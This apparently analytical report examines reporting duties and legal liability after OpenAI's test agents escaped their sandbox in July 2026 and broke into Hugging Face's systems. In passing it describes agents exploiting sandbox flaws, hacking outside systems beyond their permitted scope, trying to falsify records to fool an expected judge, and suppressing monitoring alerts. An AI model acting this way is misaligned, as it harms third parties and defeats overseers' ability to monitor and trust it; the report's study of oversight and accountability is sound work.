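The developer also has a strong interest in finding that the sandbox holds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, reviews the changes made since July, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety work. The committee may be independent of management, but it isn't an outside inspector. The safety case would be much easier to believe if an outsider could test the sandbox, read the incident logs and publish a negative result.

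## What must be prevented, reported and investigated under current law?

The safety cases OpenAI describes are voluntary, but three laws for developers of the most capable models are relevant to containment: California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. They require developers to plan for severe risks, follow their plans and report serious incidents, but they set no technical standard for sandboxes. Most of the containment failures of summer 2026 were probably too small to count as serious incidents.

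### Duties to prevent a breach

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

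The developer then has to follow its own framework. If it doesn't, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. This makes published promises about sandboxes enforceable, but the developer writes them, and vague promises are hard to violate. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

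A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

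Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the main duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (as reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

The cybersecurity duty seems aimed mainly at preventing theft of the model. Containing an agent fits better under the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission says this duty includes considering a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary.

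A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail, and providers can use it to show that they comply until a European standard replaces it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The act scheduled the Commission's power to fine these providers to begin a year later, so both the duties and the fines should apply to new models by December 2026.

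### Did OpenAI have to report the July intrusion in California?

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

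- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

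KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but neither of its two reasons quite matches the statute. The first is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The second is that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

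A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if it causes no injury or damage. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception that the evaluation is designed to bring out. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover deception during that test. If an agent had escaped from the test and caused someone's death, OpenAI would have had to report it.

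It is harder to say whether the July agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires, because the statute doesn't define "deceptive techniques". The agents got out mainly by exploiting flaws, which isn't obviously deception. But many also looked for ways to falsify their own records to fool the judge they expected, and a regulator might count that as an attempt to subvert monitoring.

The regulator would then have to show that this demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for help with a test and did limited harm. The state could answer that hundreds of agents had spread through another company's live systems without anyone at OpenAI noticing, and that the same behavior could have been far more destructive against a different target. KQED's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it depends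 on what counts as deception and catastrophic risk, not on the fact that OpenAI was running a test.

A later discovery at OpenAI looks closer to reportable deception. According to California's November lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Doing so would subvert monitoring outside a test, but the state would still have to show deception and an increased catastrophic risk.

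California's legislators narrowed the law by limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. This spares the state many minor reports, but the state may not learn about sandbox failures that hurt no one, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

California learned of many such cases only by investigating. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell because nobody has published the full list.

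SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, so people outside government would not necessarily know whether OpenAI had filed one about what happened in July. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. The law also requires another state department to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it doesn't require a review of what counts as a critical safety incident.

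Under SB 53, employees who manage these risks can report a danger to the Attorney General before anyone has been hurt, and sooner than the company has to. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That could matter in a case like the one on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue, but an employee would still need grounds to fear harm on a catastrophic scale.

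### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 clearly covers models that a developer tests but has no plans to sell, if they meet the computing threshold. Its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

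The AI Act is less clear. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the EU market. Yet Article 55 covers risks from development, and signatories to the code of practice are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life. The most natural reading is that a developer has to manage development risks for models it sells in the EU, while a research model it never sells may fall outside the act.

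That would leave a large gap in a case like July's. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had duties under Article 55 for that model, including a duty to report serious incidents even when they didn't involve customers. OpenAI might then have had to report what a few dozen agents did but not what hundreds of others did, although they all worked together.

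The act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) lists them as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The July intrusion probably doesn't meet this definition, since the five customer datasets the agents accessed appear to have held test material.

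The code of practice goes further than the act by asking signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. An intrusion into a company's live systems would probably count as a serious breach even if it did little lasting damage. The code therefore fits containment failures better than the act's definition does, but developers don't have to sign it.

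On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) links the form to the information the code requires. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the Commission's longer draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It doesn't cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

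### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as close to California's SB 53, with additions on incident response, ownership, penalties and oversight. The act defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, so most containment failures that are exempt from reporting in California will also be exempt in New York.

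The New York and California laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the intrusion had been reportable under both laws, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

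New York's rule also makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by not formally calling an event an incident, because the 72 hours begin once staff have the relevant facts. But a developer that doesn't monitor its tests may not have those facts. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July, and a 72-hour deadline would not have helped during that time.

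Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state can enforce it, so a company attacked by an agent couldn't sue under it. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a research model kept entirely in another state.

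The table compares these laws with two that cover ordinary data breaches, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Law | What triggers a report | Who has to report | Deadline | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | State emergency office; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
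| AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incident involving the model | Provider of the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Developer | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | State financial regulator; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
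| GDPR, in force | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours from learning of the breach | Regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high |
| California's data-breach law, in force | Theft of residents' unencrypted personal information | Business that owns the data | 30 days from discovery | Residents affected, and the Attorney General for larger breaches |

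### Why data-breach laws don't fill the gap

Data-breach laws require the organisation that held the data, usually the victim of the attack, to report the breach. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who won't report it. But when the attacker is an AI agent, its developer is a known company with records of the agent's actions, and may be the only party that knows about the attack.

Any duty to report personal data stolen from Hugging Face in the July intrusion would have fallen on Hugging Face, not OpenAI, although OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face did not. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no similar rule requires developers to tell the public when their models escape.

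The attacks during Irregular's tests show how this can leave everyone uninformed. Claude models took personal data, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Victims can't report a breach they haven't discovered, and data-breach law didn't require Anthropic to tell the victims.

The law could usefully also require developers to notify any outsider whose systems their agents have entered without permission. This duty would apply to any unauthorised access, so nobody would have to estimate a catastrophic risk first. The developer could tell the victim privately at once and publish later, because early publication might reveal an open weakness to other attackers. If the developer could not identify the victim, it could at least tell a regulator what it knows.

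### Federal and British law

The United States has no federal law comparable to SB 53. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the federal debate over guardrails as stalled. The Trump administration has pushed for a single federal approach instead of separate state laws, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the New York law is in tension with that effort.

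Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation of AI. In late 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. A federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would remove the only American incident reporting duties written specifically for frontier models.

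California and New York can each let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. A company could then follow one procedure instead of several.

The UK has no equivalent statute for frontier developers either. Its general laws on computer misuse and data protection apply, and the UK GDPR has the same 72-hour deadline. But these laws don't require a developer to tell the government when an agent escapes from a test. AISI tests models in cooperation with their developers, which gives it technical knowledge but not the powers of a regulator.

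### Who gets to investigate?

A report to an authority may show that a breach happened without explaining why. In late July, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

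Under METR's proposal, investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would also examine whether the agents deceived people, worked together or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

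That requires far more access than reading transcripts does. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that shorter ones could publish the basic facts sooner.

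OpenAI gave METR much of what it needed to study the agents' reasoning, but not enough to find the root cause. The company blocked experiments on the research model, chose the period under investigation and could cut non-public information from the findings. These limits might have had good reasons, such as restricting access to a dangerous model, but OpenAI set them all. A company under investigation shouldn't make the final decision about what investigators can examine or publish.

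The state laws don't solve this problem. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't give the office power to enter a laboratory, run a model or interview staff. The California Attorney General has broader powers, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a legal demand that OpenAI provide information about incidents involving its models.

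Even that may produce little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the state. Those reports are unusually informative, but they don't show whether OpenAI withheld other records the state had requested.

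The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code. This comes close to what METR wants, but it applies only to models the act covers, which may not include the research model used in July.

Investigations could also be organised as they are in transport. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and can compel companies to provide evidence. Manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board determines the probable cause and publishes its conclusions. Federal law bars the use of those conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to keep learning from an accident separate from deciding who should pay for it.

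An equivalent board for AI wouldn't need a company's invitation to investigate, so it wouldn't share METR's worry that a harsh investigation might discourage future ones. It would need staff who understand both AI training and computer security, and it would have to protect details that could help attackers. It should also be able to decide for itself which secrets to leave out of its published findings.

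Unlike a plane crash, an agent's escape from its sandbox may be known only to the developer, so a board would depend on a broader reporting duty than SB 53's. It would also need power to preserve evidence. OpenAI sensibly shut down its research model on 25 July, but investigators may need to run a model again to learn why it acted as it did. A developer should therefore have to keep the model, its training records and a copy of the failed sandbox in secure storage until the investigation ends.

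## Who is responsible when the developer ran the sandbox?

Even when an investigation shows how a breach happened, a court has to decide who is legally responsible. News reports had mentioned no ruling on the July 2026 intrusion by mid-November, although the case looks simple. OpenAI built the models, switched off their guardrails and ran the test, so it can't blame a customer for misusing its product. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but it had taken no legal action by the end of September. The lawsuits come from a nonprofit and the state of California. Neither owned the computers that the agents broke into, which limits the laws they can use.

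### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The BBC said it appeared to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

One of the state's claims is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against "unsafe experiments".

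The state also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, but failed to follow its own internal policies. Under this law, the state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

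Both claims draw on the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Foreseeability matters because OpenAI might not look careless if nobody could have expected what the agents did.

These are allegations, and some have more support than others in what OpenAI and METR have published.

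| California's allegation | Support in the public record |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out | Strong. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in May, and on 27 June they traced a network scan to the test but let it continue |
| OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later | Partial. OpenAI's own tool raised an alert on 19 July, but OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion only after contacting Hugging Face the next day |
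| OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this. OpenAI says most of the cases it has found were minor, and nobody has published the full list |
| OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were misleading | Unclear. It depends on what OpenAI promised and how its practice differed at the time |
| OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety | Unproven. The state would need internal records or testimony |

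Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker, reasoning that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case is closer than either of these to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory whose fumes drift over a town, because OpenAI was still running the agents when they did the damage.

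The known harm fell on a handful of organisations, so the state has to show a danger to the wider public. OpenAI can reply that a court has nothing left to stop, because the company has since rebuilt its sandboxes and taken its frontier training off the live internet. The state can point out that another OpenAI model escaped in September, after the company had announced tighter controls.

### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

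The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties. According to Boone, it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title doesn't mention any. Civil penalties go to the government, not to victims as damages would, so Hugging Face would probably get nothing.

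The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation, so the deception claim could cost OpenAI far more than the escapes. A trial court counted this way in a case against Johnson & Johnson over deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties.

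OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found in their own models. He added that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since July. Other labs have had similar incidents. Claude models broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests, and so did a model from Meta.

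That reply is a weak legal defence, though it may win OpenAI some sympathy. In a well-known 1932 case, a storm sank barges whose tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had radios then, but the court still held the tug owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A problem that every lab knows about is also easier to foresee. OpenAI has a better argument about remedies, since an order that binds one company would leave its competitors free to run the same kind of test.

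### What other states have done

On 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They told the company to preserve its records, including those of earlier intrusions and of staff complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them safely.

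The letter relies on press reports. One, from Reuters, describes earlier tests with disconnected monitoring systems. It also cites four people familiar with the company's practices, who said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. If true, both details would be useful evidence of carelessness, but anonymous accounts in a news report are much weaker evidence than testimony. The letter also says the agents wanted to steal an answer key, but METR's later investigation found that this was only part of their motive.

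If every such test were stopped, OpenAI might release models without knowing how dangerous they are. Requiring it to run the tests offline would have protected outsiders while losing less of that information.

Alabama followed with a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release of 24 August from the Alabama Attorney General, announces an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The release calls the incident a "massive" data breach, but the known loss from Hugging Face was five customer datasets that appear to have held test material.

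Florida was already suing OpenAI before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint from 1 June that names Altman personally and has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Although that case is about ChatGPT, Florida used it on 28 September to ask for a temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight.

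California opened its own investigation in September and may have another way to put pressure on OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. The title of the November complaint cites only the nuisance and unfair competition statutes. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state might be able to enforce it without proving that anyone was harmed.

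At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, Bot Mutiny reports.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

Negligence is the ordinary claim for harm caused by carelessness, and it fits the July events better than the laws California has used. A victim such as Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law recognises.

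California law makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. OpenAI was managing the agents, so it seems to have owed a duty of care, but that duty may not cover purely economic losses. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue for lost income, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face's main losses were probably staff time and the cost of investigating and replacing credentials, so OpenAI could argue that they were purely economic too.

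Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its property. They ran their own commands on its production systems and changed a private code repository. In a 2003 case about unwanted emails, the same court required actual damage to a computer system or interference with how it worked. The July agents did far more than send messages, but under that case a court might want evidence that the servers worked less well afterwards.

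The warnings from May to July matter most in deciding whether OpenAI breached its duty of care. Courts often use a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. On 27 June, the precaution was to pause one test. The comparison weighs against OpenAI because its staff had already seen the agents using the package mirror as a way into the internal network, and the possible harm included attacks on any company the agents could reach.

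OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July may be even better evidence because it is more closely connected to the attack. The run that staff allowed to continue on 27 June ended about a week later, and the attack on Hugging Face came from runs after the restart. If OpenAI had stopped the first run on 27 June but made the same repairs, the attack might still have happened. By 7 July, the company knew that agents had taken over the mirror, yet it gave them another mirror with an internet connection.

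OpenAI can argue that it behaved reasonably given what it knew, because it made repairs before restarting the tests and the agents then found new flaws. Arguing that its senior leaders didn't understand the importance of the message board is unlikely to help much, because California law generally treats a company as knowing whatever its employees know and ought to pass on.

The harm was foreseeable if OpenAI could have foreseen its general kind, which was agents getting onto the internet and breaking into someone else's computers, even if nobody could have predicted the exact attack. Anthropic had published its account of Claude Mythos Preview's escape in April, and in May OpenAI's own agents had reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face accounts. Nobody had publicly described hundreds of agents organising an attack together, so OpenAI can more fairly argue that it couldn't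 have foreseen the scale of the harm than that it couldn't have foreseen the kind.

Two California rules would affect such a trial. AB 316, a law in force since January, stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though OpenAI could still dispute foreseeability and causation, or blame other people. The other rule stops a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so the micro VMs and network controls that OpenAI added after 20 July wouldn't count as an admission that the old sandbox was inadequate. Without that rule, companies would have a reason to delay repairs.

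A negligence claim by Hugging Face would probably be strong on breach and foreseeability and weaker on the type of loss. If an agent had destroyed customers' data or disabled hospital equipment, that weakness would largely disappear.

### Is testing a hacking agent abnormally dangerous?

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out has to pay for the harm even if they were careful. The idea comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water escaped from a reservoir into a neighbour's mine. California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 1948 to an exterminator whose cyanide gas spread from a basement and poisoned a worker in the pharmacy next door. Both cases involved failed containment, which makes them natural comparisons for an escaped agent.

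American courts usually consider six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- whether the activity is common
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

Only a few companies run thousands of unguarded hacking agents, so the activity is uncommon. It is also valuable because developers and defenders need to know what a model can do. Where the activity takes place matters little when an agent can reach computers anywhere. The dispute will therefore probably depend on the risk and on whether reasonable care can remove it.

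Each side's best argument on negligence hurts it on strict liability. If Hugging Face shows that OpenAI could easily have prevented the attack by disconnecting the mirror, it proves negligence but also suggests that the activity is safe when done properly, which weakens a strict liability claim. If OpenAI replies that no reasonable precaution could have contained such capable agents, it weakens the negligence claim but strengthens the case for strict liability.

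The evidence partly supports both positions. OpenAI's strongest models later broke out of hardened virtual machines in a planned exercise, which suggests that even careful containment can fail. But fully disconnecting a hacking test from the internet would keep its agents away from strangers' servers and barely affect the results. Negligence seems the better rule for an offline test, while strict liability makes more sense when a developer deliberately gives a highly capable, unguarded agent internet access, as AISI did in its July test.

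The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Under that rule, a developer would have to pay for every accident, so it would have a reason to find precautions that a court would never think of requiring, and also to run fewer dangerous tests. Running fewer tests is a drawback if they would have revealed a danger before release, but the developer is better placed than a stranger to insure against the risk.

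A court could avoid the argument in Hugging Face's case, because this kind of strict liability normally covers physical harm to people and property. The separate rule for defective products doesn't fit well either, because it applies to products that a company puts on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale.

### Who had the intent to hack?

Computer-crime laws most directly describe what the agents did. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent forbids knowing access without permission. But these laws require intent or knowledge, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face.

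A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is trying to overcome that problem with a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the case as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as a virus. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

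Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue directly under California's hacking law. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets others sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the organisation had spent its resources on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. LASST has a plausible case on this point, but OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is part of LASST's normal work.

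LASST has two ways to show that OpenAI knew. One is to cite what the agents wrote. Some wrote that they were acting outside the permitted scope, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written that, a court could treat the company as knowing it. But courts attribute people's knowledge to a company, and the leading American summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of whoever uses them. Under that view, an agent's written reasoning is evidence of what the program did, not of what OpenAI knew.

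The other way is through OpenAI's staff. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the allegation is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards.

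The US Supreme Court has described willful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misusing the mirror. But knowing that agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network isn't the same as knowing that they would break into another company's. When the server failed a week later, staff investigated and made repairs rather than avoiding the facts. Unless internal messages show that someone expected further break-ins and chose not to look, the evidence points to negligence or perhaps recklessness.

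AB 316 doesn't fill this gap. It bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, but knowledge is part of what LASST has to prove, not a defence. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 doesn't apply, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

The federal law would be no easier to use. It allows civil suits only in certain cases, such as when the victim has lost at least $5,000, and it specifically excludes suits over negligently designed software.

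Requiring intent for a crime is sensible, because otherwise a programmer could go to prison over a bug. But it also means that a company can run software that hacks a stranger, read the software's description of the hacking, and still not have committed the offence. The knowledge requirement becomes easier to meet with each incident. OpenAI now knows what its agents can do, so if it ran the same test again in the same sandbox, its claim not to have expected an attack would be much harder to believe.

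LASST's proposed order has the same weakness as its claim. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing agents to do so, so OpenAI could comply and still have another accidental escape. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the industry to change how they develop models. An order requiring disconnected tests and automatic shutdown after an alert would do that more directly, and a judge could check whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

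### How much of the blame belongs to others?

The agents also benefited from other people's mistakes. In a California negligence case, a jury can divide fault by percentage among everyone who contributed, including the victim. As an illustration, suppose Hugging Face proved economic losses of $1 million, and a jury gave OpenAI 80% of the fault, JFrog 10% and Hugging Face 10%. Hugging Face could recover $900,000, which is the total minus its own share. It could collect all of that from OpenAI, because a victim doesn't have to pursue each defendant separately for economic losses. OpenAI would then have to pursue JFrog for $100,000.

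JFrog made the flawed package software, and its mistakes helped cause the escape. But nearly all complex software has undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI chose to make this program part of the boundary around highly capable hacking agents. From late June, OpenAI also knew more than JFrog about how agents were exploiting the software. JFrog would bear more responsibility if it had promised that the software was suitable for containment, or had known about a flaw and not fixed it.

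The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies to check their suppliers carefully and have robust contracts with them. A contract could determine whether JFrog has to reimburse OpenAI, but it wouldn't limit what Hugging Face could claim, since Hugging Face never signed it.

Other people's carelessness made the attack easier. Some had left credentials in public places, including 14 for Hugging Face that gave the agents an early foothold, and a Modal customer had an application with no login. But leaving a system exposed doesn't give anyone permission to enter it. Some of these people were victims too, and it would be strange to make them pay a large part of the cost.

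ExploitGym's creators have an even smaller share of the responsibility. Their apparently impossible tasks and their published description of a judge influenced the agents, but OpenAI chose the sandbox and decided to let some agents run for days. Holding researchers liable for publishing a hard test would discourage useful work and make nobody safer. ExploitGym's creators could still help by marking tasks they suspect are impossible.

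No outside evaluator ran the July test, and METR arrived only afterwards, so it shares none of the blame. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, the evaluator built the environment, and the developer supplied the model and told it that it had no internet access. If both companies should have checked the connection, both were careless. Hiring an evaluator doesn't necessarily relieve a developer of responsibility, because under American law a company that hires a contractor for unusually risky work often remains liable to bystanders. The two companies can decide in their contract who bears the final cost.

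Hugging Face's systems had at least two serious weaknesses, and the agents spread quickly once inside. A jury could find that a company that processes strangers' files should have separated its systems better. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and many well-run companies might have done no better against hundreds of cooperating agents. Its share of the responsibility should be small unless it had ignored specific warnings about the flaws.

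The division of fault would matter only if Hugging Face sued for damages. Whitmer told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" why it hasn't, but didn't explain them in the published remarks. The two companies have reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face's security teams special access to its models. In the cases now before the California court, OpenAI can't reduce a penalty or avoid an injunction just by showing that the victim had weak security.

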